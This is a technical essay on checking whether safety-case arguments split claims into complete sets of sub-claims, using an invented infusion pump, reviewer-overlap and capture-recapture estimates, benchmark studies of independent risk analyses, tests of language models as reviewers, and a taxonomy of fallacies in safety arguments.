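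A list-based rule needs different treatment. The GSN standard gives an example in which a factory press is argued to be safe "by addressing all identified operating hazards", with the list of hazards attached to the strategy. The sub-claims concern an operator's hands in the plunger, hands in the drive machinery and upper body in the drive machinery. The coordinator should withhold this list and give the reviewers the method the hazard analysts used to produce it. The reviewers then repeat a small part of the analysis.

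Sometimes the definitions are missing or too vague to use. Barrett and colleagues had to adopt their own definition of severe harm because the safety case they were reviewing did not contain one. In a reconstruction test, the coordinator should return such a claim to the author before going further. Otherwise each reviewer will guess at the meaning, and nobody can tell whether their lists of sub-claims differ because of the guesses or because of the system.

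The author doesn't need test results for any of this, so the reviewers can start as soon as the rule exists. An omission is much easier to fix then than after a year of collecting evidence for the wrong set of claims.

### Deriving and matching

The reviewers should know the field but should not have helped write the argument. With only one reviewer, the author can't tell whether a difference between their sub-claims reflects that reviewer's personal view or one that most competent people would share. A nurse and an engineer would make a better pair than two engineers from the same office, who have probably learned to worry about the same things.

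Each reviewer works through the prescription item by item. Engineers often use guidewords for this kind of search, such as "more", "less", "early", "late", "other than" and "as well as". "As well as" might lead a reviewer to ask whether the patient could receive something in addition to the drug. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends guidewords for challenging arguments partly because the reviewer can stop after applying every word to every part. Stopping there is justified only if the set of guidewords is complete.

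The reviewers also note anything else the step would need, such as a claim that small errors do not combine into a large one. They date their lists and hand them in. They put ideas that arise later in discussion on a separate list, because those ideas are no longer independent. Barrett and colleagues kept the doubts each member recorded on first reading. When the team returned to these doubts at the end, it found a few significant points that it had not developed further.

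Two sub-claims may mean the same thing without sharing a word, so the coordinator should ask whether each reviewer's claim could be false if all the author's sub-claims were true. "The patient receives the prescribed amount, to within 10 per cent" is not in the author's table, but the author has covered it because it cannot be false if "not too much" and "not too little" are both true. "The drug enters a vein" is not covered, since it could be false even if all five of the author's sub-claims were true. The coordinator then applies the same test in reverse to find any author's claims that the reviewers' lists do not cover. A second person should check the results, since a coordinator who knows what the author meant may be too quick to count a claim as covered.

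### Sorting the differences

A difference between two lists may have any of five causes, and only some of them are faults in the argument.

| Kind of difference | How to recognise it | Possible example for the pump | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | A sub-claim follows from the rule, but the author does not have it | No claim that the drug enters a vein | Add the sub-claim |
| Extra | The author has a sub-claim that does not follow from the rule | "Nurses can hear the alarm" | Move the claim or change the rule |
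| Another grouping | The lists cover the same ground but divide it in different places | "The nurse enters the right dose" and "the pump delivers the dose entered" | None, if the coverage is the same |
| Another level of detail | One list has a single claim where the other has several | "Right amount" in place of "not too much" and "not too little" | None, if the coverage is the same |
| Another reading of a term | People wrote different claims because they understood a word differently | "The patient" as whoever is connected to the pump | Define the term |

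One claim may also correspond to parts of several others. Gao and colleagues divide failures into single random ones and systematic ones that affect several components together. They note that human error can be either, because a technician may make a mistake once or calibrate every instrument wrongly in the same way. If the author has a claim for each kind of failure and the reviewer has one claim about human error, the coordinator has to compare the reviewer's claim with both of the author's.

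The author has to take part in the sorting, since nobody else knows what some of the claims were meant to cover, but should not make the final decision. The working group's guidance describes "conservatism bias" (rejecting new evidence because it contradicts established beliefs) as a particular danger for people who have spent months or years on a safety case. Such an author may describe every omission as a difference in level of detail. If the reviewers disagree, they can ask the author to show which existing sub-claim would be false if the failure they raised occurred.

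### The result for the pump

In this invented example, two reviewers carry out the test for the pump. Reviewer A derives six sub-claims and Reviewer B derives five. The table compares their lists with the author's.

| Sub-claim | Author | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right drug | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not too much | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Not too little | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Right time | Yes | Yes | Yes |
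| Right patient | Yes | Yes | No |
| No air or contamination | No | Yes | No |
| Right route into the body | No | No | Yes |

The author omitted a sub-claim about the drug's route into the body. If the needle slips out of the vein, the pump may push the drug into the surrounding tissue. The right patient would still be receiving the right drug in the right amount at the right time, so all five of the author's sub-claims could be true while the drug caused serious harm.

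A contaminated drug clearly differs from the one prescribed, even if the name on the syringe is correct. Air in a vein can kill, and no other part of the safety case deals with it. The author could still object that an air bubble is not a drug, so the parent claim does not cover it. The better response is to define "the drug delivered" as everything the pump puts into the patient, and to accept both the air and contamination parts of A's claim.

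B's list has no claim about the right patient because B again read a term differently, taking "the patient" to mean whoever was connected to the pump. The author's sub-claim is good, but the parent claim was worded so that a competent reader could conclude the sub-claim was unnecessary.

Before the test, the bound on the doubt about the parent claim was 0.08. That figure relied on the side-claim that the list was complete, which the test showed to be false. The doubt about the side-claim is therefore 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out. If the author adds the two missing sub-claims with a doubt of 0.01 each, and the assessor again has a doubt of 0.03 about the side-claims, the bound becomes 0.10. The argument is better despite the higher bound, because 0.08 was never justified.

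### Overlap ratios and capture-recapture

The overlap ratio of two lists is the number of items on both divided by the number on at least one. A and B found seven sub-claims between them and share four, so their ratio is 4/7, or 0.57. The author and A share five of six (0.83), and the author and B share four of six (0.67).

A high ratio means two people agree, but they may both be wrong. The author and A agree the most, but neither thought of the route. The ratio also changes with the level of detail. If everyone had combined "not too much" and "not too little" into "right amount", A and B would share three of six sub-claims, and their ratio would fall to 0.50 without any change in what either had considered. The ratios are most useful for comparing several splits that the same people reviewed at a similar level of detail. An unusually low ratio suggests the rule is hard to follow.

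Capture-recapture is a way to estimate how many items nobody has found. To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later catch a second batch. If four-fifths of the second batch have marks, the first catch probably contained about four-fifths of the fish in the lake. Software engineers have used the same idea to estimate how many faults remain after several people have inspected a document.

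For the pump, four of B's five sub-claims were also on A's list, which suggests that A found about four-fifths of all the sub-claims there are. A found six, and six is four-fifths of 7.5. As a formula:

estimated total = (A's sub-claims × B's sub-claims) / shared sub-claims = 6 × 5 / 4 = 7.5

A and B found seven different sub-claims between them, so the estimate is that about half a sub-claim is still missing. Taken literally, this would make a doubt of 0.03 about completeness look much too small. However, the formula depends on several assumptions that are rarely true of sub-claims:

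- There is a fixed number of sub-claims to find, all at the same level of detail.
- The reviewers work independently, so that A's finding a sub-claim makes B no more or less likely to find it.
- Each reviewer is equally likely to find any of the sub-claims.
- The coordinator has matched the lists correctly.

The assumption that all sub-claims are equally easy to find is probably the weakest. Almost anybody would think of the wrong drug, but few people would think of air. Obvious sub-claims appear on both lists and increase the overlap, which makes the estimate too low. If there were also twenty obscure failures that neither reviewer could have imagined, the estimate would still be 7.5. Similar training between reviewers also makes the estimate too low. Reviewers from very different fields may each find what the other misses, which can make the estimate too high.

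The numbers are also far too small for a reliable estimate. If the coordinator had accepted one fewer match, the estimate would have been 6 × 5 / 3 = 10, and with one more it would have been 6. If only the author and A had made lists, it would have been 5 × 6 / 5 = 6, which would have suggested that A's list was complete, but B's route claim shows that it was not. With lists this short, the coordinator can treat the estimate as a reason to ask another reviewer, but never as evidence that a list is complete.

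### Deciding what to repair

Adding the two missing sub-claims would repair the author's list, but the rule also needs revising, because neither reviewer derived all seven sub-claims from it. The rule does not specify what a prescription contains, so each person had to recall the items from memory. A clearer version would be, "For each item in the prescription (patient, drug, dose, route and time), write one claim for every way delivery can differ from it. Then write one for anything the patient receives that is not in the prescription."

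This rule should produce more agreement, partly because it reveals more of the answer. A high ratio in a second test would therefore not be directly comparable with the ratio in the first. The second test would also need new reviewers, since A and B now know all seven sub-claims.

The parent claim needs repair when people disagree about its terms, as they did about "the patient" and "the drug delivered", and may need it when the author cannot support a new sub-claim. Suppose the pump's manufacturer has no evidence about the route because nurses insert the needle. The manufacturer could limit the parent claim to infusions in which the needle is correctly placed in a vein, but the hospital would still need an argument that nurses place it correctly. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group recommends this kind of rewording when the evidence for a claim is inadequate, but says the author must work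 back up the argument and check every claim that depends on the weakened one. An author who keeps adding conditions may end up with a claim too narrow to be useful, such as the working group's example, "The system is safe on Tuesdays".

The author should also record the differences that did not lead to a repair. The working group's guidance points out that a finished argument can't show who reviewed it or how the author dealt with their comments. It adds that this record is especially important when a comment led to no change. If the author rejects a reviewer's sub-claim because the pump's design rules out that kind of failure, the next engineer to change the design needs to know the reason.

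### What a match does not prove

Even the combined list of seven has a gap. The author's "right time" claim is only that each dose starts within 30 minutes of the prescribed time. If both reviewers also thought only of when a dose starts, nobody has considered how fast it goes in. A pump could start on time and deliver the prescribed amount in five minutes instead of an hour. With potassium chloride, that could stop the patient's heart. The author can cover this by extending "right time" to the end of each dose. A reviewer who had divided the dose into rate and duration would probably have noticed the problem, so it can still help to group the same material differently.

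Shared blind spots like this one may come from the reviewers' training or from the material they receive. If the system description leaves out the pump's wireless connection, neither reviewer is likely to derive a claim about somebody changing the dose remotely. The GSN standard similarly warns that two analyses used as evidence may appear independent but start from the same flawed model of the system.

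Comparing the argument with outside sources can help a reviewer find missing sub-claims. Nurses learn the "five rights" of giving medicine: the right patient, drug, dose, route and time. The author could have found the missing route claim by checking the table against this list, although the list would not have helped with air or contamination. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) proposes making such comparisons a regular part of the reasoning behind safety decisions. Those responsible would have to show that a safety justification agrees sufficiently with outside sources, or explain why it does not.

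A match between lists is also no evidence that the claims on them are true. Gao and colleagues give the example of the Fukushima nuclear plant, where engineers had identified tsunamis as a hazard and built a seawall. Two independent reviewers would presumably have listed tsunamis too. But the engineers underestimated how high a wave could be, and the 2011 tsunami reached 13 to 14 metres.

A match means even less if the rule already lists the sub-claims, as "Argue over wrong drug, wrong dose, wrong time and wrong patient" does. The coordinator can check for this before the test by asking whether someone who knows nothing about pumps could write the sub-claims from the rule alone.

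### What a mismatch does not prove

Gao and colleagues expect different teams to produce different safety cases from the same input, because more than one structure is valid. A team given only the pump's parent claim might divide it by component, and its list would share almost nothing with the author's, though the two arguments could be equally good. The reviewers therefore receive the rule as well as the parent claim. Once the author has fixed the dimension, most legitimate reasons for different lists disappear, though differences in grouping and detail remain.

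Reviewers can also be wrong. A reviewer who does not know that the pump gives only one drug at a time might add a sub-claim about two drugs reacting in the tube. The author does not need that sub-claim, but if the system description did not mention the one-drug restriction, the author should add the restriction to the description, since the argument depends on it.

An assessor may sometimes want sub-claims that differ from the applicant's. In their nuclear example, Gao and colleagues chose a claim about how the protection system interacts with its surroundings. An applicant would more likely have one branch showing that the requirements are safe and another showing that the finished system meets them. The chosen claim draws on both branches, so the assessors could use it to check whether the applicant had connected them properly. This is useful, but it does not test whether the applicant's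 own split is complete.

### A cheaper version

The full test takes too much time to use on every split. Barrett and colleagues needed about four person-months for one round of review of a single safety case. A large case may contain dozens of splits, and each would need two reviewers, a coordinator and a meeting with the author.

For a low-stakes step, one colleague who has not seen the argument can spend fifteen minutes writing down the sub-claims, using only the parent claim, the definitions and the rule. The colleague then marks any differences from the author's list. Nobody needs to calculate ratios, and the author only has to answer the apparent omissions. A language model could supply another list in seconds, but Yu and colleagues tried four models as reviewers of assurance cases and concluded that people still need to refine the models' output.

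If no colleague is available, the author can put the draft away for a week and then derive the sub-claims from the rule again. This is the weakest version of the check, because the author will remember much of the original list. The GSN standard recommends that people reviewing their own organisation's arguments imagine they are responsible for accepting the system and ask what they would find unconvincing. That may help the author approach the rule differently.

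The full test is most useful near the top of the argument, where an omission affects everything below it, and for unfamiliar systems with no established list of failures. The quick version is enough for a claim such as "the pump contains no latex", because the author can also compare the sub-claims with the parts list. If the quick version reveals an omission the author cannot explain, they should repair the step and ask new reviewers for a full test.

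## How far independent analysts agree

If two reviewers derive different sub-claims from the same rule, the rule may be vague, or competent people may differ that much whenever they work separately. To judge which, the author needs to know how unusual such disagreement is. The best evidence comes from exercises in which several teams analysed the same reactor system or chemical plant. Those teams were not writing safety cases, but they had to list the ways a system could go wrong, which is close to splitting a claim by hazard.

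Two teams can disagree about which events belong on the list, or about how probable the listed events are. Only disagreement about the list is directly relevant to a set of sub-claims. If two reviewers of the infusion pump both write "the patient receives the right drug", their lists match on that claim, even if one reviewer thinks it much more likely to be true.

### Benchmark exercises on reactor systems

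The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a series of exercises to find out how uncertain probabilistic risk assessment was. Poucet (1991), in *Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development*, reviews four of them, which covered system reliability, common-cause failures, human error, and accident sequences.

In the exercise on common causes, ten teams analysed the auxiliary feedwater system of the Grohnde nuclear reactor in Germany, according to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis* (1987). The teams had to identify failures that depend on one another, model them and estimate their probability. Fifteen teams from eleven countries took part in the exercise on human error, Poucet (1988) reports in *Survey of methods used to assess human reliability*.

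Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) recall in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that in the earliest exercise, on systems reliability, the error ranges that teams gave for their own estimates were significantly narrower than the spread between the teams. A team's confidence in its own analysis was therefore a poor guide to what another team would conclude. The same may well be true of an assessor who puts the doubt about a side-claim at 0.03.

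### Seven teams at one ammonia plant

Lauridsen and colleagues reported on ASSURANCE, a European project that ran from 1998 to 2001. Seven teams from six countries analysed a plant that stores ammonia for a fertiliser factory. The teams came from a consultancy, a regulator, a university and several research institutes. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes of ammonia and ten smaller pressurised tanks, and it received ammonia by ship, truck and pipeline. All the teams had the same documents, a site visit, and the answers to every team's questions.

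Each team chose its own way of looking for hazards, so the teams in effect applied several decomposition rules to the same question about the plant. Some began with an accident and worked back to its possible causes. Others considered how each device might fail or each process variable might deviate, as in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which uses guidewords. The rest divided the plant into areas and looked for possible releases in each, mostly with checklists.

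The scenarios the seven teams selected differed "substantially in detail", but every team found the most important hazardous events. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to compare independent lists, but the agreement covers only the scenarios left after the teams had discarded those with minor consequences. Also, nobody had an independent list of everything that could go wrong at the plant, so an event that all seven teams missed could not have been counted as important.

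Lauridsen and colleagues note in a footnote that the teams agreed on the scenarios that mattered most for calculating the risk to people nearby. They warn that assuming the same agreement about preventing accidents would be misleading, because the methods differed greatly in their ability to identify hazards and the measures against them. A safety case usually needs to cover both the risk to people nearby and the prevention of accidents.

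Below the level of major accidents, the lists differed much more and overlapped only partly, because two teams included only the ammonia releases themselves, while others traced the failures and errors that could lead to each release. Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that they could describe differences in completeness but hardly measure them, so the project did not produce an overlap ratio.

To compare probabilities, the coordinators had to give all the teams the same set of accidents. The table shows the lowest and highest estimates for five of these accidents.

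| Accident | Lowest estimate, per million years | Highest estimate, per million years | Highest divided by lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major leak from the feeding pipe | 0.18 | 4.6 | 26 |
| Rupture of a pressurised tank | 0.4 | 13 | 33 |
| Rupture of the refrigerated tank | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Failure of the connection to a ship | 13 | 8,000 | 615 |
| Failure of the connection to a truck | 0.15 | 2,100 | 14,000 |

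These factors are rough. For the rupture of a 10-inch pipe, the estimates differ by a factor of 6 in the project's summary table but by a factor of 20,000 in an earlier table of the same report. By either account, competent teams disagreed far more about probabilities than about which major accidents to consider.

### Different events under the same name

The teams disagreed partly because they used different databases of failure rates, or took different figures from the same one. They also made different assumptions about what they were estimating. For the leak from the feeding pipe, the pipe lengths they considered ranged from 10 to 1,000 metres. For the 10-inch pipe, one team allowed for 20 hours of use a year, while others assumed it was always in use.

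The refrigerated tank caused a similar problem. One team considered only a rupture of the roof, and another included the chance that ammonia would spill over the concrete wall around the tank. Both gave their figure under the heading "rupture of cryogenic tank". Lauridsen and colleagues rated the definition of the scenario highest among the sources of uncertainty in the calculated risk.

Disagreement about probability can hide disagreement about the items being judged. In a reconstruction test on the infusion pump, two reviewers may both write "not too much", but one may mean the total dose and the other the rate. Their lists look identical until someone asks whether one reviewer's claim could be true while the other's is false. Lauridsen and colleagues recommend that participants in a benchmark discuss the common assumptions thoroughly at the start. A coordinator can do the same with the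 definitions, as long as the discussion does not reveal the author's sub-claims.

The teams agreed more closely on how the accidents ranked by likelihood than on the probabilities themselves. All six teams that estimated probabilities ranked the catastrophic rupture of a truck's tank among the least likely accidents, and four ranked the failure of the connection to a ship among the most likely.

The seventh team counted how many independent failures would have to happen before each accident, and reached almost the opposite conclusion. It placed the truck's tank among the most likely accidents and the connection to a ship among the least likely. The team counted safety barriers without considering how strong each one was, so a barrier that fails once a month counted as much as one that fails once a century. Lauridsen and colleagues attribute the different result mainly to this.

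### Studies of failure lists and inspections

In *Is Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Reliable?* (2009), Shebl, Franklin and Barber asked two groups of hospital staff from the same organisation to analyse the use of the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. Both groups used failure mode and effects analysis, in which a team lists the ways each step of a process could fail and scores each failure. Only about 17 per cent of the individual failures were common to both groups. Using the same method in the same organisation therefore does not guarantee similar lists.

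There seems to be little evidence of this kind for HAZOP or for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method for finding unsafe control actions. Researchers have more often compared methods. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, for example, had 21 students apply STPA and two older methods to three systems, including a train door controller and an anti-lock brake. They reported in 2015 that the students found more kinds of software safety requirement with STPA but took longer. This result does not establish that STPA is repeatable, because two people could each produce a longer list with it and still find different things.

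Software inspection is a better setting for testing capture-recapture, because researchers can use documents whose faults they already know. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (2000), Briand, El Emam and colleagues compared estimates from several statistical models with the actual number of defects. When there were too few inspectors, no model was accurate enough, and the estimates could be much too low. This supports the earlier caution about estimates from two reviewers.

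In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether people who work separately make mistakes independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without cooperating. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million test cases and found that different versions failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if the failures were independent. Some inputs were difficult, and several programmers mishandled them. Reviewers of the pump who have never met could likewise all overlook air in the tube because it is an obscure danger.

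### What agreement to expect

These studies suggest that competent reviewers will usually share the main items, but their agreement will fall quickly as the items become more detailed. This is only a rough guide, since a plant's major accidents differ from the sub-claims of a safety case, but it does mean that a coordinator should not set one pass mark for the overlap ratio. A ratio of 0.2 between two lists of fifty detailed failures would be close to the hospital result and would not suggest a fault in the rule. The same ratio between two short lists of main headings would be surprising, and the coordinator should check whether the reviewers understood the parent claim the same way.

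The coordinator can allow for this by comparing the lists at the author's level of detail. Suppose a reviewer of the pump lists twelve ways the wrong drug could reach the patient, and the author lists nine others. If all of them come under "right drug", as they may, the two people agree about the split. The difference between their lists matters at the next level down, where the author has to split "right drug" further to support it.

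No published experiment appears to have tested whether people derive the same sub-claims from a parent claim and a stated rule, or whether the rule increases their agreement. The students in the experiment that Graydon and Holloway describe rated finished steps instead of deriving their own. The ammonia project offers some indirect support for a rule, because the six teams with broadly similar approaches ranked accidents similarly and the team with a different approach did not. But one team is very little evidence, and ranking accidents that have been supplied is easier than thinking of them.

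Other evidence suggests the effect would be modest. The hospital groups used the same method but produced mostly different lists. Lauridsen and colleagues report that analysts using the same computer code have obtained significantly different results, because so much depended on how they used it. A decomposition rule is more specific than the name of a method, so it may produce more agreement. To find out, researchers could give one group of reviewers the parent claim alone and another group the parent claim with the rule, then compare the overlap within each group.

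### Language models as reviewers

Language models are fast enough that an author can use one on every split. In November 2025, Yu and colleagues published a test of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as reviewers of four published assurance cases that people had written in GSN. One case was for a pump that patients use to give themselves painkillers, and another was for part of Baidu's Apollo self-driving system.

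The models applied the four stages of Kelly's review method, from understanding the argument to criticising it, as separate criteria. Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt. The simplest described GSN and the criterion, the second added step-by-step instructions, and the third also included an example of a finished review. They ran every combination five times and obtained 960 reviews.

In each review, the model scored the argument from 1 (entirely correct) to 5 (entirely flawed). The average scores were similar, all between 2.5 and 3.75, but the models' scores for the same argument showed little or no agreement beyond chance. Yu and colleagues measured this with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 if several raters always agree on the same items and about 0 if they agree only as often as chance would produce. Kappa ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, and nine of the twelve values were negative.

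Kappa in its usual form treats a disagreement between scores of 2 and 3 as seriously as one between 1 and 5, so it may exaggerate the differences. It also compares only the scores, not the faults the models found, so two models could list the same faults but give different scores, or give the same score for different reasons.

Adding instructions and then an example to the prompt did not consistently increase agreement. For the criterion of criticising the argument, which includes checking its coverage, kappa rose from −0.15 with the simplest prompt to almost 0 with instructions and 0.15 with both instructions and an example. For the criterion concerning the argument's form, it fell from 0.06 to −0.02 and then −0.08. With only four assurance cases, these changes could be due to chance.

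One of the researchers then rated all the reviews on the same scale of 1 (best) to 5 (worst), using guidelines agreed with a colleague. For criticism of the argument, with the fullest prompt, the four models' average ratings were between 1.1 and 1.3 for how informative their reviews were, but between 3.0 and 3.55 for how useful they were. The reviews were specific and well explained but not much help to the argument's author. This is risky because a busy author may assume that a detailed review is also a careful one.

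Yu and colleagues did not compare the models with human reviewers, and had no complete list of the faults in the four cases, so they could not calculate what share each model found. They did know of some faults in the arguments' form, including repeated labels and claims with no support. In the case for the painkiller pump, two claims had the label G3. The claim that overinfusion "is mitigated" had no support, but the claim about underinfusion was supported. DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the unsupported claim and suggested evidence for it, but Gemini 2.0 Flash reported both as unsupported.

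In one review, GPT-4.1 found all the repeated labels in the pump case, but all four models sometimes missed repeated labels and unsupported claims. They also raised false alarms about documents that the arguments cited but that Yu and colleagues could not supply. An author can dismiss one such objection quickly, but a long list takes time to check and may hide a valid one.

These mistakes are weak evidence of how well a model would notice a missing sub-claim. Finding two identical labels takes careful reading, while thinking of air in the tube takes knowledge of pumps, and a model might be better at one than the other. The four models also date from 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. A test of newer models would still need a list of known omissions and a group of human reviewers for comparison.

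### Generating defeaters and sub-claims

Researchers have also used language models to suggest defeaters. Yu and colleagues cite three projects from 2024 that used GPT models for this, and Yu's team also asked for defeaters in its own test. There, DeepSeek-R1 produced the objection that two claims about the Apollo system relied on the same testing logs, which might not cover both the system's design and its operation. The objection is reasonable, though a reviewer could raise a similar one whenever two claims share evidence. Yu and colleagues call it a rebutting defeater, but it is closer to an undercutting one, because gaps in the logs would not show that the system was unsafe.

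According to Yu and colleagues, a critical review by Graydon and Lehman in 2025 concluded that more research was needed to establish whether language models can do this kind of assurance work. They also cite work by Diemert and colleagues from the same year on the risks, which include people relying too heavily on the models' reviews and the effort of correcting those reviews.

A model that looks for defeaters normally reads the finished argument, as all the models did in Yu and colleagues' experiment. In a reconstruction test, it would have to derive the sub-claims without seeing them. Work on generating whole assurance cases is closer to this task. Yu and colleagues describe a 2025 project by Odu and others in which GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o generated cases from patterns written as formal rules. But a pattern may already specify many of the claims, leaving the model to fill in only the details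 of the system.

Another difficulty is that the models may have encountered some of the published cases in training, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. This matters even more when a model derives sub-claims, because it could reproduce the author's list from memory and appear to confirm it. A fair test therefore needs an unpublished argument.

### Correlated errors between models

An author might try to get independent lists by asking several models. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues examined the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models chose among them at random, they would match a third of the time.

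Models from the same company or with the same architecture tended to make more similar mistakes. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them, so buying access to several of the best models is an unreliable way to get independent opinions. The 60 per cent figure comes mostly from questions with fixed answers and does not carry over to sub-claims, but the likely causes of the correlation, such as similar training data, would still be present there.

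For the infusion pump, four models might all use the "five rights" that nurses learn and write one sub-claim for each. Every pair of lists would have an overlap ratio of 1, and the capture-recapture estimate would be 5 × 5 / 5 = 5, which suggests that nothing is missing. But none of the lists would include air or contamination. The models would agree because the "five rights" are a familiar list in the training data, and asking a fifth model would probably add nothing.

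The models' lists can still be useful as suggestions. Even one model would probably have supplied the route claim that the pump's author overlooked. The human reviewers should finish their own lists before seeing a model's, to avoid anchoring. The coordinator should then count a nurse's list and four models' lists as two independent checks for omissions, not five.

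## Common gaps when the split is left unexplained

Comparing two lists of sub-claims shows only which items are in one list but not the other. A split can also fail when its list is complete, for instance because the author counted one test twice or used a word with different meanings at different levels. These faults are hard to see when the author has not written down the rule and the side-claim, because most readers will supply their own reason for accepting the step.

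### Faults in three published safety cases

In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), Greenwell, Knight and colleagues looked for bad reasoning in real safety cases. They had already studied failed systems, including a low-altitude warning system whose failure contributed to an airline accident, and they suspected that faulty arguments were common. They found eight publicly available safety arguments and picked three that people without specialist knowledge could follow.

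One of the three arguments concerned a plan to reduce the minimum vertical distance between aircraft over Europe so that more could fly at once. Another was for an underground radioactive waste store in the Opalinus Clay, a rock formation in Switzerland. The third was a preliminary study for a single safety case covering all European airspace. Two members of the team read each argument separately, marked any reasoning they thought was faulty, and then agreed on a joint list. The table shows their counts. The number found by both is calculated from the totals.

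| Safety case | Material they read | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Found by both | Agreed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical separation | Nine pages of GSN diagrams | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Waste store | 22 pages of prose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole airspace | Two pages of GSN diagrams | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |

For the waste store, the reviewers later decided that one of A's three objections was mistaken. The overlap ratio for the vertical separation case is only 4/29, or 0.14, but this exaggerates the disagreement because the argument used one weak inference repeatedly, and B marked every instance while A marked only the first few.

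Greenwell and colleagues concluded that fallacies are prevalent in safety arguments. But three cases chosen for their readability are weak evidence about safety arguments in general, and an air traffic controller might have thought some of the missing reasons too obvious to write down. The team examined only the form of the arguments, so these counts are not evidence that the airspace or the waste store was unsafe.

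The taxonomy draws on five general catalogues of fallacies, leaving out entries considered unlikely to appear in a safety argument, such as emotional appeals and deliberate deception. It merges the rest into 33 fallacies in eight categories: circular reasoning, diversionary arguments, fallacious appeals, mathematical fallacies, unsupported assertions, anecdotal arguments, omission of key evidence, and linguistic fallacies. The fallacies are grouped by the type of argument in which they appear, so a reviewer reading a statistical argument, for example, can look up what might be wrong with it without already suspecting a particular problem.

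The taxonomy has a close match for most of the ways a decomposition can fail, but it has no named entry for a split that mixes two dimensions, overlapping sub-claims counted as separate support, or alternatives mistaken for joint requirements. This may be partly because Greenwell and colleagues left out formal fallacies, reasoning that a machine can check a purely deductive argument. Confusing "and" with "or" is a formal fallacy, but few authors write their arguments in a form that a machine could check.

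Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials to test whether the taxonomy helps reviewers detect faults, but their 2006 paper has no results from them. *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues, 2016) still described reviewing as manual work that requires expensive expertise.

### Sub-claims that cover too little

Suppose an author claims that a workshop crane will not drop the engines it lifts, and supports this with three sub-claims: the rope, the hook and the brake are each strong enough. All three could be true, and the crane could still drop an engine if the sling holding it to the hook broke. The argument is missing a sub-claim about the sling, so the side-claim that the list includes everything that holds up the load is false. In the taxonomy, this is omission of key evidence.

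A reviewer can find the gap by following the engine's weight upwards, from the sling to the hook, the rope, the drum and the roof beam, and asking at each part which sub-claim would be false if that part failed. The author should then write down the rule "one claim for each part that carries the load" and derive the list again from it, because only adding a claim about the sling would still leave out the beam.

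A related gap appears when the author assumes that the identified hazards are the only ones. For example, a bakery might compile the hazard log for its gas ovens from ten years of accident reports. The log would include burns and trapped fingers, but not explosions if none had ever happened. Greenwell and colleagues use a similar case to illustrate "arguing from ignorance", in which an author claims that the list of hazards is complete because there is no evidence of others. They do not count the argument as a fallacy if the author cites a sufficiently thorough search that found no others.

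The usual sign of this gap is the word "identified" or "known" in the sub-claims but not in the parent claim. Tim Kelly described the gap in a 2008 article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", which *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) summarises. In Kelly's example, a GSN diagram contains the claim that "all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, although the real argument about mitigation is much less straightforward.

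To repair the step, the author has to describe the search, including the possibilities the team rejected. Greenwell and colleagues ask for the rejected possibilities in the case of the waste store, where a panel of experts chose which scenarios to analyse. A critic can judge whether the panel should have kept a scenario only if the argument includes some of the dropped scenarios and the reasons for dropping them. If the author has no good account of the search, they can only restrict the parent claim to identified hazards, so that whoever approves the system at least knows that the claim covers no others.

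Sub-claims may also be narrower than the parent claim in system, setting or time. The waste store is supposed to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years, yet its safety argument rests on the assumption that anyone who disturbs it will have present-day technology or moderate developments of it. Greenwell and colleagues find it hard to imagine how this assumption could have been avoided, but point out that unforeseen inventions could make the analysis irrelevant.

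More ordinary cases are easier to fix. A railway might claim that its trains can stop within 900 metres in normal service and cite tests of one new train on dry rails. The side-claim is that worn brakes and wet leaves make no important difference, which is false. The taxonomy lists several faults of this kind, including "unrepresentative sample" and "oversimplification" (evidence from a model that nobody has shown to match the real system).

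A reviewer can underline every system, condition and date in the sub-claims and look for those restrictions in the parent. The railway could test worn brakes on wet rails, or use known friction data to argue that the dry results carry over with a certain margin. It could also limit the parent claim to dry rails, but it would then need another argument for the autumn.

### Sub-claims that do not combine as the author assumes

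One of the arguments in the whole-airspace study divided the airspace into geographic areas. Even if each area followed its own safety rules perfectly, an aircraft could still be in danger when a controller in one area handed it to a controller in the next. The failed side-claim is that the whole airspace is safe if each area is safe. Greenwell and colleagues call this fault "fallacious composition". Their reviewers all marked the same two instances of it, and agreed completely on no other type of fault.

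When each sub-claim is about one part and none is about a boundary or connection, a likely problem is that parts that are safe alone are harmful together. The author should add claims about the boundaries, in this case about how controllers hand over aircraft, including to airspace outside the scheme. Risks that are each acceptable can also add up to too much, so the author needs a budget for the total risk.

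A split can also be confusing when it mixes two dimensions. For example, a safety argument for a gas boiler might have three sub-claims, that the burner, the gas valve and start-up are each safe. The burner and the valve are components, but start-up is a phase of use. If the claims about components cover every phase, the claim about start-up adds nothing. If they cover only normal running, the argument has no claim about shutdown, when gas may seep past a valve that has not fully closed. The side-claim should be that the list covers the whole of some dimension, but this list mixes components and phases, so there is no single dimension for it to cover.

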